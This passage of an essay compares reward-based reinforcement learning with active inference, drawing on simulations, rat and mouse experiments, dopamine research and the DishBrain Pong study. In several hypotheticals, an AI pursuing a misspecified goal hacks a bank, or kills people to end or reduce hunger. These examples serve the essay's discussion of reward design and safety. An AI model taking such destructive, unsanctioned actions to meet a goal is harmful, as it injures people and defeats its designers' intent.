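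A reward theorist can close this gap by letting reward depend on the agent's beliefs. The information the monkey gains is the drop in its uncertainty, and a designer could write a rule that rewards that drop. Some reinforcement learners already plan using their beliefs and how those might change. The result would not be a textbook reward function, but neither is Byrnes's, which depends partly on what an animal is thinking. The translation into his theory is therefore easier than into the version of reinforcement learning that proponents of active inference usually criticise.

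### The frozen lake with preferences set from rewards

The frozen lake task, in which an agent must find a frisbee and avoid a hole, shows how much the choice of notation matters in practice. Sajid and colleagues ran each agent for 500 episodes of up to 15 moves and repeated this 200 times. If finding the frisbee is worth 100 points and falling in the hole 0, the active inference agent's preferences of 4 for the frisbee and −4 for the hole correspond to a β of 0.08 per point.

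The experimenters compared this agent with three reinforcement learners. Two used Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each square without building a model of the lake. One of these moved at random a tenth of the time, while the other started by moving entirely at random and gradually stopped. The third was a Bayesian learner, which kept track of its uncertainty about the effects of its moves and the location of the reward, and used these beliefs to plan. The average scores out of 100 were:

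| Agent | Frisbee stays in one place | Frisbee and hole swap several times |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a tenth of moves random | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random moves phased out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |

When the frisbee stayed in one place, active inference and Bayesian reinforcement learning both learned to reach it in fewer than ten episodes, and the difference between them was well within the margin of error. Active inference did far better when the frisbee moved, because its model already included both layouts.

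Sajid and colleagues then tested the translation more directly, keeping the frisbee in one place. They varied the reward for reaching the frisbee, the reward for falling in the hole and the penalty for being anywhere else. Each time, they gave the active inference agent preferences with the same relative weights as the rewards. It behaved almost identically to the Bayesian reinforcement learner, and both solved the task as soon as the frisbee had a positive reward. The Q-learning agent was more sensitive to the changes, for example taking shorter routes when every extra step carried a penalty.

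When the experimenters removed all rewards and preferences, the Q-learning agent ended up walking in a circle, while the other two kept seeking information. In these tests, an agent's behaviour depended more on whether it tracked its own uncertainty than on whether its goal was a reward or a preference. But the lake is a very easy test, with nine squares and a single goal. It would not reveal differences that appear only when an agent has to balance several moderately good outcomes, as in the choice between plans A and B.

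### How designers set preferences in practice

The people who build active inference agents have to choose C. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) complain in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that their field has paid hardly any attention to how to do this. Byrnes makes nearly the same complaint about reward functions.

Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of setting an agent's preference in a grid of nine squares. The agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. They could see where they were but had to learn what their moves did. Some had a "hard" preference, with almost all the probability on one square. Others had a "soft" preference, which also gave some probability to other squares, depending on how close they were to the target. Half of the agents had the same preference throughout. The other half had what Torresan and colleagues call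 goal shaping, a different preference for each step that led them along a particular route.

Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes. At the start of an episode, an agent could choose among 256 sequences of four moves, only six of which reached the target. All ten agents with hard preferences and goal shaping reached it in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft preferences and goal shaping took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Without goal shaping, performance improved, dropped sharply at around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60 per cent of the agents succeeding in most later episodes. But these agents discovered all six routes and learned more about the grid. The researchers suggest that they might cope better if something blocked one of the routes.

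The agents without goal shaping also sometimes gave a better score to routes that missed the target than to routes that reached it. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the way active inference measures distance from the preference. An agent is unsure where a rarely tried route leads, and a vague prediction can be closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of being in the wrong square.

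Suppose the agent prefers to be in the target square with a probability of 0.92 and in each of the other eight with a probability of 0.01. A familiar route reaches the target on the fourth move, after passing through three other squares. Because the agent is certain that it will be in each of those three, each adds about 4.6 to the score, for a total of about 13.9 over the whole route. On an unfamiliar route, the agent might consider all nine squares equally likely after each move. Each move then adds only about 1.9, for a total of 7.6. The unfamiliar route therefore gets the lower, and so better, score, because the agent's ignorance increases the entropy of its predictions.

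A reward maximiser with the same beliefs would choose differently, even though the conversion formula gives both agents the same goal. If the reward for each square is ln C, its expected reward is −13.9 for the familiar route and −16.4 for the unfamiliar one, so it would take the familiar route.

Torresan and colleagues see a benefit in the mistake, because it encourages an agent to try routes it knows little about. But they conclude that setting the preference "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". In their view, soft preferences act like rewards that guide an agent all the way to its goal, while hard preferences act like rewards it gets only on arrival. Goal shaping corresponds to reward shaping, in which designers add rewards for intermediate steps. They also point out that, in larger systems, researchers often keep the reward function from an existing reinforcement-learning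 task, include the reward in what the agent observes and make the agent prefer high values.

### The thermostat and the lizard

Even if the two notations are equivalent, one may be easier to think with. Byrnes (2023) argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that describing goals as predictions makes simple systems harder to understand.

One of Byrnes's examples is a thermostat in which a metal coil moves as the temperature changes and switches on a heater. Engineers normally describe this as a feedback system with a set point. In active inference terms, the thermostat "predicts" that the room will stay at a constant temperature, and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what would happen if the coil were slightly sticky, if two thermostats both had to be on before the heater would start, or if the heater could come on only once an hour. He thinks people would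 find these questions easy if they pictured a feedback system but would struggle if they reasoned in terms of predictions.

He also objects that this use of "predict" hides an important difference. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather produces a signal that it has adjusted to resemble future weather, and nothing in the thermostat does this. If both of them predict, he says, the word no longer picks out the human cortex's special ability to build detailed models and use them to plan.

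His other example is a lizard that moves to warm places when it feels cold and to cool places when it feels hot. Suppose its brain runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose reward is the outside temperature when the lizard feels cold, and minus the outside temperature when it feels hot. One could also say that the lizard predicts a constant body temperature and acts to make that prediction true, but Byrnes thinks this adds confusion and no benefit.

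The lizard example is weaker than the thermostat example because Byrnes assumes that the lizard's brain runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm. A description in terms of reward will necessarily be clearer, because it describes the assumed mechanism. If the brain instead stored an expected body temperature and compared each plan with it, active inference would give the more direct description. Only research on lizards could determine which mechanism they use. Someone discussing the post raised a similar objection, and Byrnes replied that he had assumed the algorithm for the sake of argument.

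The thermostat also raises a problem for the idea that every system with a goal has a reward function. Its owner chooses the temperature by turning a dial, which is a physical part of the device. The thermostat does not learn, so no reward trains it. One could describe its behaviour with a reward function or a prediction, but neither would correspond to a part of the device.

Jeff Beck, a defender of the free energy principle, replied to Byrnes in the discussion of the post. He agreed that the two types of agent can be mapped onto each other with a suitable reward function and method of inference. In his view, the real difference is in how the two theories define an agent. Reinforcement learning defines an agent by how it forms beliefs and what reward it maximises, while the free energy principle defines it by the long-run pattern of its observations and actions. For a thermostat, this pattern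 would include how often the room is at each temperature and whether the heater is on at the time. The pattern covers actions as well as outcomes, whereas C usually covers only outcomes.

Beck argues that this definition is better because it relies on what an observer can measure. Suppose a lizard stays on a hot rock. It may like the heat, or it may want to cool down and wrongly believe that everywhere else is hotter. An observer who sees only the lizard's behaviour cannot tell which is true without further assumptions about how the lizard forms beliefs. Beck also compares his project to mathematicians' work on set theory after Bertrand Russell discovered a contradiction in the intuitive idea of a set. The everyday idea of an agent might have a similar problem that only a precise definition would reveal.

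Byrnes replied that if he understood a robot's algorithm well enough, he could predict everything it would do, even without a rigorous definition of its beliefs. This is a good answer for an engineer, who can read the code, but it is less helpful to a neuroscientist, who has to infer the algorithm from outside. Byrnes also said he was unsure what the code of an AGI based on active inference would contain in place of a reward function. The frozen lake program contains a list of preferences instead, though it is a small system.

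Beck goes further and says that one can describe any part of any physical system as an agent that maximises some reward. If so, being able to describe an active inference agent this way is not enough to support Byrnes's conclusion, because one can describe a rock this way too. The better evidence is that in the working examples, engineers had to enter the prior preference, C, before the agent would pursue the goal they intended.

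### Which of the four questions the equivalence settles

The equivalence means that something other than learning about the world has to specify the content of a goal, even when the goal is written as a belief. If C gives every state the same probability, the conversion formula gives every state the same reward. The agent may still seek information and varied outcomes, but it has no reason to prefer warmth to cold, however much it knows about either.

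The formula also implies that an engineer who writes C has in effect written a reward function, and has taken on the same risks. Suppose the AI that Byrnes imagines, whose task is to increase a bank balance, has a strong prior preference for a high balance. If β is large and hacking the bank is the surest way to a high balance, the AI will hack the bank, just as a reward maximiser would. A lower β would make it less single-minded, but the entropy term rewards variety, not honesty. The formula cannot show, however, that an engineer must write C. If an agent learned its preferences from experience, the formula would turn them into a learned reward function.

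The equivalence covers only how the agent chooses among plans, so it does not show that a scalar reward signal trains the agent. Someone could accept it fully and still deny that a brain-like AGI would learn from reward the way Byrnes describes.

The proofs also don't settle whether designers could change an agent's goals without changing its knowledge. They compare the actions that agents choose, and two programs can choose the same actions while storing their goals very differently. One program might keep its preferences, C, in a separate list that an engineer could easily edit. Another might have the same preferences built into its expectations about what leads to what, as when Friston and colleagues turned the best policy for a task into a belief. A reward function would describe both programs equally well, but only the one with the list would have anything like the slot in the source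 code that Byrnes expects.

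## Are goals and beliefs separate parts of the brain?

Two programs can choose the same actions while storing their goals differently, so a proof that they behave the same way cannot show which one a brain resembles. Byrnes gives two arguments that the brain handles goals and beliefs separately. Experimenters have tested this more directly by changing what an animal wants and seeing whether what it knows has to change too.

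Goals and beliefs can be separate even if the brain stores them in the same place. A household might write its shopping list and its record of what is in the cupboards on the same sheet of paper. If both include flour and there is none in the cupboard, the record is wrong and should be corrected, but the shopping list is not wrong and someone should buy flour. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, while a desire is a reason to change the world. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) uses "Humean", after David Hume, for theories in which action requires both beliefs and desires, and desires do not reduce to beliefs.

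### What a failed action does not teach

Byrnes gives his first argument in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. Suppose someone expects a falling ball to bounce, but it stops dead. They see both that their prediction was wrong and what the right one would have been, so their brain can use every detail of the difference to correct its model. Now suppose they tell a joke at dinner and nobody laughs. They learn that the joke failed, but not what they should have said instead.

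Predicting the ball is a self-supervised learning problem, in which the next observation supplies the correct answer. Choosing a joke is a reinforcement learning problem, in which the learner has to try things and see how they turn out. Byrnes accepts that one equation can cover both problems but argues that the brain needs at least partly different algorithms to solve them.

Byrnes acknowledges that the critic in an actor-critic system, unlike the actor, does receive a correct answer, because the reward that arrives shows what it should have predicted. But he places the critic mainly in the striatum and the world model mainly in the cortex, so he still counts them as two systems.

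The argument is weaker for an agent that plans. Friston and colleagues simulated a car that worked out how to park from a model it already had of its own motion, without trial and error. Similarly, someone with a good model of their friends can imagine how a different joke would have gone. An agent can therefore use what it has learned from prediction errors to work out what it should have done.

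Even so, the car's program has to keep its destination fixed when planning its pushes, however far away the car is, whereas it has to revise its estimate of the car's position to fit the observations. The equations of active inference likewise use the prior preference C to rank plans and not to interpret observations. Byrnes's argument therefore supports a difference in how the brain uses goals and beliefs, but it does not show that the brain stores them separately, because two algorithms can share one memory.

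In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (March 2023), Roman Leventov agrees that recognising things and selecting actions are almost always implemented separately. But he thinks researchers should also study the system that the two form together. He compares them to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces, say, images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Someone who examined each network alone would miss what happens when they train against each other. Leventov also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who holds that perception has no point without action and that people perceive the world in the way that is useful to them.

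These are good reasons to study perception and action together, but they do not show that goals and beliefs are inseparable. An engineer can replace one of the two networks. Seth's point implies that an animal's goals affect what it notices, and so what it learns. Its world model would then reflect its past goals, but someone might still be able to give the animal a new goal without erasing the model.

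Leventov's description of active inference helps Byrnes's case. He describes goals as beliefs about the future, and in the discussion below his post he explains that the algorithm takes such a belief as a parameter, a value that a programmer can set without rewriting the rest of the program. Leventov also doubts that the free energy principle explains where these beliefs come from, and the view he finds most coherent is that active inference has to assume them.

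### Wanting without expecting

In December 2024, Byrnes added a second argument to his post, that wanting something is different from expecting it. Someone who buys a lottery ticket wants to win but expects to lose, and someone on the way to have a tooth out expects pain but does not want it. These cases would be puzzling if wanting something were just a way of expecting it. Byrnes says he has not seen any proponent of active inference deal with this problem in a way that makes sense to him. Leventov wrote his reply 21 months before this addition, so it does not address the argument.

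The psychologists Yon, Heyes and Press had already raised a similar objection in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), using the example of someone reaching for a mug. According to active inference, the brain predicts that the hand is already at the mug, and reflexes move the hand until the prediction is true. To maintain this false prediction, the brain has to give less weight to sensations that reveal where the hand really is. But people can monitor a movement while they make it, and they correct their reach if something unexpectedly disturbs it. They seem to simultaneously represent where the hand is and where they want it to be.

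Yon and colleagues also give clinical examples. Some people with an addiction feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect not to enjoy. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel a strong urge to do something they believe will have no effect. These cases are harder to explain if a single kind of state serves as both belief and desire.

A brain also has a practical reason to revise goals and beliefs differently. If wanting money automatically made people expect it, they would often misjudge how much they had. In the discussion of his post, Byrnes points out that people rarely keep opening their wallets expecting to find a large wad of cash. In his account, sensory prediction errors train the world model and reward does not, so a belief gets no extra support from being pleasant.

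### Can a confident belief do the work of a desire?

The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that predictive processing can explain motivation without a kind of state separate from belief. In his view, desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which lead to action. Someone who wants coffee in effect predicts that they are already tasting it, then makes the prediction true by brewing some. The brain gives this prediction such high precision that it resolves the mismatch by acting instead of revising the prediction.

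Yon and colleagues object that precision is zero-sum, so more weight on a prediction means less weight on the evidence against it. Suppose someone's body temperature has fallen to 34 °C while their brain predicts 37 °C. If the brain's estimate is a weighted average of the two, it depends on the weights as follows:

| Weight on the prediction | Weight on the evidence | Estimated body temperature |
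|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 36.97 °C |
| 50% | 50% | 35.50 °C |
| 1% | 99% | 34.03 °C |

If 99 per cent of the weight were on the prediction, the person would try to get warm but would hardly notice being cold. If that weight were on the evidence instead, they would know they were cold but would lose the expectation that should make them act. An equal split would give a temperature between their actual one and the one they need. A real person can know that their temperature is 34 °C and want it to be 37 °C, which requires two separate numbers.

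A defender could say that one level of the brain's hierarchy holds on to 37 °C while another tracks the actual temperature. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels might not distinguish beliefs from desires. But a brain that holds both numbers still distinguishes them somewhere, so it has the separate component that Clark hoped to do without.

Learning causes a further difficulty, which Junker and colleagues take from the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose a person drinks because they confidently predict that they drink water when thirsty. This prediction has to survive long periods without water, or they would stop looking for any. But if they learn that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change at once. The brain could add an exception for contaminated water, but it would also need a vast number of exceptions for every other situation in which drinking is a bad idea. The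 explanation is much simpler if desires are separate from beliefs. When the person learns about the contamination, they come to prefer shop-bought drinks to tap water, without having to change their other beliefs.

Junker and colleagues argue that readers of the literature often confuse two theories. In what they call optimistic predictive processing, an agent stubbornly expects good outcomes and acts to make them come true. Clark's account is of this type. In preference predictive processing, which Friston and others introduced in 2015, the agent ranks its plans by expected free energy. Programs of this type usually keep their knowledge in two tables. Table A specifies what the agent will observe in each state of the world, and table B specifies how its actions change that state. A third table, C, contains the prior preference.

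Junker and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It explores its surroundings, finds only blue, and correctly learns to expect blue everywhere, but its preference for red does not change. What the agent wants therefore differs from what it expects, which Byrnes thought active inference could not allow. His second argument works against the optimistic theory but not against the newer one, because the newer theory includes the distinction he was defending.

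Some proponents would deny this. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, which describes a preference as a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature just means a probability distribution. Whether a distribution acts as a belief or a desire depends on what the agent does with it. The agent revises A and B to fit its observations, and uses C as the standard for choosing its plans. This reply is convincing, because calling C a belief does not change how the agent uses it.

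Junker and colleagues conclude that goals need their own way of changing as well as a separate table. If the agent revised C from the same observations and by the same rule as its other beliefs, it would come to prefer whatever it saw most often, and its wants and expectations would gradually converge.

Others still defend reducing desire to prediction. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* gives feelings a role in setting precision, so that a desire makes some opportunities for action stand out as inviting. This may describe well what it is like to want something. But if feelings determine which predictions get more weight, the source of the feelings plays much of the role that Byrnes assigns to innate drives.

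The newer form of active inference therefore does have a separate component, C, at least in its algorithms. C is separate in these computer programs because programmers put it in its own table. Experiments are needed to determine whether brains have anything similar.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, repeatedly showed rats a metal lever for a short time and then gave them a taste as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to find the lever repulsive. The experimenters then depleted the rats' bodies of sodium, a condition the animals had never been in before. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, even though they had only ever found such strong salt disgusting.

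The lever signaled salt both before and after the rats' bodies changed, so the rats did not need to learn anything new about it. The change in their bodies was enough to make the lever attractive.

An agent that learns only by storing values could not do this. Take the squared drive from Keramati and Gutkin's theory, and suppose the lever always leads to one unit of salt. For a rat at its set point, the salt gives a reward of 0 − 1 = −1, so the lever's stored value becomes −1. For a rat that is three units short, the same salt gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, but the stored value is still −1. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the rat is three units short each time, the value rises to −0.4 after the first taste and 0.14 after the second. The agent would find the lever attractive only after tasting the salt twice, whereas the real rats did not need to taste it at all.

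An agent could match the rats if it stored what the lever leads to and calculated how good that outcome would be given its body's current state. It would then value the lever at 5 as soon as its body ran short of sodium. The result is therefore a problem for the simplest version of actor-critic learning, but not for versions that combine a world model with a reward that depends on the state of the body.

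The theory that predicted the result concerns incentive salience, the power of a cue to attract an animal and make it want something. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1980s, Toates proposed that the appeal of a learned cue depends on the animal's current bodily state, just as food is more pleasant when one is hungry. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, published in 2009 by researchers including Berridge, turned this into a model in which a cue for salt becomes attractive before the animal has tasted salt in its new state. It also describes earlier experiments in which salt-deficient rats sought out a plain bitter or sour liquid because that taste had once accompanied salt. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, rats also put more effort into actions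 they have learned to associate with salt, even during their first deficiency.

Active inference can accommodate the result if the preference for salt depends on the body's sodium level. The rat's knowledge of the lever can then stay the same while its preference changes. But a rat that has never been short of sodium cannot have learned that salt ends a shortage. The modeller therefore has to give the rat something innate, either a preference for the taste that grows when sodium runs low or a belief that the taste will restore sodium.

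This innate content also seems to rely on a crude cue. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* explains that sodium-deprived rats like lithium chloride as much as ordinary salt, probably because the nerve fibres that respond to the taste of sodium also respond to lithium. They do not like potassium chloride as much. In a ten-minute test with a bottle of each, potassium solution made up only about a tenth of what they drank. Byrnes would expect an innate drive to make mistakes like the one with lithium, because it has to depend on a signal that a fixed detector can recognise.

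The same paper simulates rats whose reward comes from restoring their sodium level. The simulated rats prefer sodium and lithium to potassium, as real rats do, but the modelers tuned the simulation to produce the potassium result. A change in bodily need immediately changes the reward for a drink, but the stored value of choosing that drink changes only after the animal has drunk it. The equations as written would therefore not reproduce the instant change that Robinson and Berridge saw, although the modelers say their wider framework can adjust such values to the body's needs.

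Sodium depletion also changes how dopamine neurons respond to salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that, under normal conditions, these neurons' activity fell below its resting level when rats tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced a peak larger than the peak for sugar. Information about the body's sodium must therefore reach these neurons or the circuits that control them.

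Cortical-column theories did not predict the salt result, but it fits Hawkins's division well. The neocortex could keep its model of the lever while older structures changed what the rat wanted. But the change may not have happened entirely outside the cortex, because Robinson and Berridge found increased activity in the orbitofrontal cortex as well as in several deeper structures. Even if wants come from a separate source, the brain may still need the cortex to work out which objects satisfy them.

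The experimenters changed the rats' sodium level but left intact their innate rule that salt is good when sodium is low. The same rule then gave a different result. This is strong evidence for separability, because it shows that an animal's current wants can change without its knowledge changing. It does not show how the rule itself could be edited, which limits the comparison with source code.

### Switching on hunger and training a dish of neurons

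In 2011, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson reported using light to activate a small group of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that promote feeding. Activating only about 800 of these cells made well-fed mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice needed no training, and the stimulation made them eat rather than drink.

This result fits Byrnes's view that the hypothalamus supplies innate drives, although his theory came later and so did not predict it. Hawkins could say that the stimulation made the older parts of the brain signal hunger to the neocortex. A proponent of active inference could say that it gave the mouse false evidence that its body lacked energy, and the mouse then tried to correct the shortage. On that account, the neurons carry information about the body, and the preference for being well fed lies elsewhere. Either way, activating a few innate cells was enough to make a mouse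 want food, without any change needed in what it knew about food. Eating alone could be a reflex, so the salt experiment gives better evidence that such signals affect the appeal of things an animal has learned about.

Leventov's reply cites an experiment that might seem to be evidence against this view. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues, including Friston, connected human and rodent neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong. The neurons received predictable stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and random stimulation when it missed. The researchers reported signs of learning within five minutes. If the neurons had learned to avoid unpredictable input, they would have acquired goal-directed behaviour without an innate reward.

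The result is open to doubt. A commenter on Leventov's post noted that the neurons hit the ball only about once per rally on average and improved very little. Byrnes also doubts that they learned the game. He adds that we can learn little from loose neurons about how an assembled brain works, and that the two kinds of stimulation differed in strength and frequency as well as predictability. Even if the neurons did learn because of a general tendency to avoid disorder, the experimenters determined what that tendency made them do by choosing to deliver random stimulation after a miss. If the experimenters had reversed the rule, the same tendency would have trained the neurons to miss.

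### Rival accounts of dopamine

None of these findings depends on Schultz, Dayan and Montague's proposal that dopamine signals errors in predicting reward. Neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine does, and that disagreement is easy to confuse with one about where goals come from.

Active inference treats dopamine as a signal of confidence in plans. On this view, a salt-deficient rat's dopamine neurons respond strongly to salt because the taste makes the rat more confident that drinking will lead to what it prefers. This can accommodate the reversal in the recordings, but it does not explain why a rat short of sodium prefers salt. The theory has to assume that as a prior preference. If dopamine does signal confidence, actor-critic theorists would have to revise their account of learning, but an innate source could still determine what the rat tries to get.

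Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine helps mice learn what causes a reward. In temporal-difference learning, an animal looks forward from a cue and predicts how much reward will follow. Jeong and colleagues proposed that the animal instead looks back from a reward and works out what caused it. If a light comes on ten times and juice follows only once, an animal looking forward would learn that the light is a poor sign of juice, while an animal looking back would learn that the light came before all the juice it received.

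Jeong and colleagues concluded that dopamine release fitted their own account and not the reward-prediction account. This seriously challenges the usual interpretation of the monkey recordings. But an animal that looks for causes still has to decide which events are worth explaining. A thirsty mouse has more reason to find out what led to juice than what led to a faint noise. An innate circuit could make the juice important, whether the animal learned by predicting rewards or by looking back for their causes.

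Greenstreet and colleagues reported in 2025 that one dopamine signal does not carry value. They trained mice to respond to different sounds and studied dopamine in the tail, or rear end, of the striatum. The signal reflected how far the mouse's action differed from the expected one. It strengthened the link between a sound and an action the mouse had repeated, regardless of how good the outcome was. This would help an animal form habits.

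This kind of signal fits theories in which dopamine has several functions better than it fits a theory with a single reward signal. Byrnes already expects many training signals, so he can accommodate it, but he cannot count it as evidence for innate reward. Greenstreet and colleagues also found that the signal could not support reward-guided learning on its own. A mouse that only repeated its past actions would have no reason to start choosing the one that earned it a drink. In their account, the signal works alongside reward prediction errors, which first teach the mouse which actions are rewarded.

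So the reward-prediction account of dopamine could be wrong without weakening the case for an innate source of goals. The account could also be right even if the reward comes from something learned, such as the young songbird's memory of an older bird's song. Recordings of dopamine can show how an animal learns from what matters to it. To find out why those things matter, researchers have to change the animal's needs or the circuits that monitor them, as they did with salt and hunger.

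### From bodily needs to learned goals

Salt and food are the easiest cases for a theory of innate drives, because the body has a measurable need for them and a fixed detector can recognise them. Nobody has an equivalent way to switch on a desire to be free or to get out of debt. In Byrnes's own account, such goals depend on both innate drives and values that the striatum has learned over many years. These goals may be separate from the person's knowledge of money or politics, but no single innate circuit contains them.

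This affects what an engineer could change in a finished machine. If the machine calculated the value of each plan from its world model and its current reward function, a new reward function could change its choices at once, much as sodium depletion changed the rats' response to the lever. If it relied on stored values, its old goals would persist until further experience replaced them. A brain-like machine would probably do both, so correcting a bad reward function after training might not correct all the goals that function had already produced.

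## Must someone specify the goals, or can they be learned?

Evolution gave rats the rule that salt is good when sodium is low, and in most artificial agents a programmer supplies the equivalent. But some researchers have built agents that start with no preferences and learn them from experience or experts. If a brain-like AGI could learn all its goals this way, its builders would not need to write a reward function or prior preference, and the last step of Byrnes's inference would fail.

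### Agents that came to prefer holes

Sajid and colleagues point out that a good reward function is hard to write, and argue that active inference avoids the problem because an agent can learn its own preferences. They tested this on the frozen lake, this time with a program that began with no preference among the three possible scores (positive, neutral and negative) and could revise its preferences as it went along.

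In fifteen runs, the agent could learn about the lake but not acquire preferences. It explored without revisiting squares and took new routes in later episodes. In another ten, it could acquire preferences but not learn about the lake. Sometimes it fell into the hole first and could not get out, so it kept observing itself there until its fifteen moves ran out, and it came to prefer being there. Sajid and colleagues describe the agent as concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". When it kept reaching the frisbee instead, it came to prefer the frisbee. In a final ten runs, the agent could do both. It explored at first, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole.

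The agent learns its preferences by counting. It keeps separate counts for each move of an episode, so it can prefer safe squares for the first three moves and the hole on the fourth. Suppose that the count for each score starts at 1 and rises by 1 whenever the agent observes that score. If the agent is in the hole on its fourth move in every episode, its preferences for that move change as follows:

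| Episodes so far | Preference for the hole | Preference for the frisbee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 85% | 8% |

After five episodes, the agent prefers the hole to the frisbee by six to one. The preferences that Sajid and colleagues set by hand favoured the frisbee by about 3,000 to one, and the agent would have to fall into the hole nearly 3,000 times to prefer it that strongly. But six to one is enough to make the agent go to the hole, because nothing else favours the frisbee.

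Sajid and colleagues count the hole-seeking agent as a success because, in active inference, an agent succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it. A designer who wanted the agent to seek the frisbee would call it a failure. The designer avoids writing the wrong goal by giving up control over which goal the agent learns.

The counting rule would also be dangerous for an animal. Sajid and colleagues argue that the outcomes an agent can achieve are ones that keep it viable, which is true on a simulated lake where falling into a hole does no harm. But an animal that learned this way during a famine would come to prefer hunger. An agent's designer could prevent this by making some preferences hard to change. If the count for the frisbee started at 1,000 and the count for the hole at 1, the counts after five falls would be 1,000 and 6, and the agent would still prefer the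 frisbee. But the designer would then have written a preference for the frisbee.

### Learning preferences from experts

An agent can also learn its preferences by watching others. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) proposes learning them from recordings of an expert.

Their program learns which observation usually follows which in the recordings, and treats what the expert would observe next as what the agent should prefer to observe next. It then gives each step a reward:

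reward = ln p(next observation | current observation) + curiosity term

One test was the mountain car, which has to back away from its goal to gain speed. Suppose that experts at the bottom of the valley roll left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent of the time. Ignoring the curiosity term, rolling left gives a reward of ln 0.9, or about −0.11, and rolling right gives ln 0.1, or about −2.30. The agent therefore has a reason to roll left even if the goal is on the right. A preference that only favours positions near the goal would discourage that move.

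Shin and colleagues trained the preference for each task on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations and averaged the results over 50 runs. On the mountain car, agents with a hand-written preference for the goal learned very little, while agents with the learned preference did well. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the hand-written preference worked but took longer. The curiosity term made no significant difference. The method did better than an older technique for inferring rewards from behaviour, but copying the expert's actions worked about as well as the method on the mountain car and better on the pole. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were simple and that learning was unstable.

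Nobody wrote down the finished agent's preference, but someone had written a reward function for the experts it learned from. Those experts were computer programs from a public collection, which other programmers had trained by reinforcement learning, and the new agent acquired a version of their goal. With human experts, the goal would come from human motives, and the engineer would only have to choose whom to record.

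### Beck's proposal to start from observed human behaviour

Jeff Beck, the defender of the free energy principle who replied to Byrnes, wants to use a similar method to make AI safer. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026), a podcast interview, he considers an AI that responds to an instruction to end world hunger by killing everyone. He blames whoever specified the goal so naively. Beck thinks writing a reward function by hand is dangerous, and proposes to estimate one from what people already do.

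The engineers would first record how often people take various actions and how often various outcomes follow, including how many people go hungry. They would then work out a reward function that leads an AI to produce the same pattern. Such an AI would do as well as people do on average. To improve on this, the engineers would change the target slightly, perhaps to a little less hunger, and check the consequences before changing it again. In an earlier version, set out in the discussion of Byrnes's post, Beck also required the AI to keep to the pattern of human actions while pursuing the new outcomes. He acknowledged that some combinations of outcomes might be impossible to reach.

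Suppose 8 per cent of people go hungry and the engineers ask for 7 per cent. The AI could reach that target by killing some of the hungry. Beck's method would discourage this because the death rate would rise above the recorded level, and because killing is rare among human actions. Both safeguards depend on the engineers' records. If the list of outcomes left out deaths and the list of actions was too coarse to separate killing from other uses of force, the method would not discourage killing.

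Byrnes likes the aim of an AI that follows human norms, but doubts that anyone could collect the data it would require. Most of what people do is invisible, such as deciding what to think about, and even a visible movement may be either deliberate or caused by a gust of wind. He also points out that people would want an AGI to invent new things, which no record of past outcomes would include. This objection is the most serious, because better measurement wouldn't solve it.

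Someone would still have to choose goals under Beck's proposal. Engineers would decide whose behaviour to record and which outcomes to change. Beck says that people still specify the goals of AI systems and will probably do so for a very long time. He worries that people might one day do little except select reward functions.

### Neurons that learned to play Pong

The best-known experimental evidence for goal-directed learning without reward comes from DishBrain, which connected cultured neurons to a game of Pong. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues tested the prediction that neurons will act to avoid unpredictable input in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). Each array of electrodes held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, an essay on the ethics of the experiment.

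Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. The location of the stimulation indicated the ball's position along one axis, and its rate, from 4 to 40 pulses a second, gave further information about the position. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second and the game continued. When it missed, the cells received unpredictable stimulation for four seconds, and the ball then set off in a random direction.

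Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the last fifteen. They analysed 239 sessions with mouse or human cells and 160 control sessions, which included arrays without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and simulated games in which random noise moved the paddle. Only the cultures that played the game improved significantly. The human cells started out worse than most of the controls, but by the end both kinds of cell had longer rallies than every control group. In further experiments, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback and concluded that structured feedback was important for learning.

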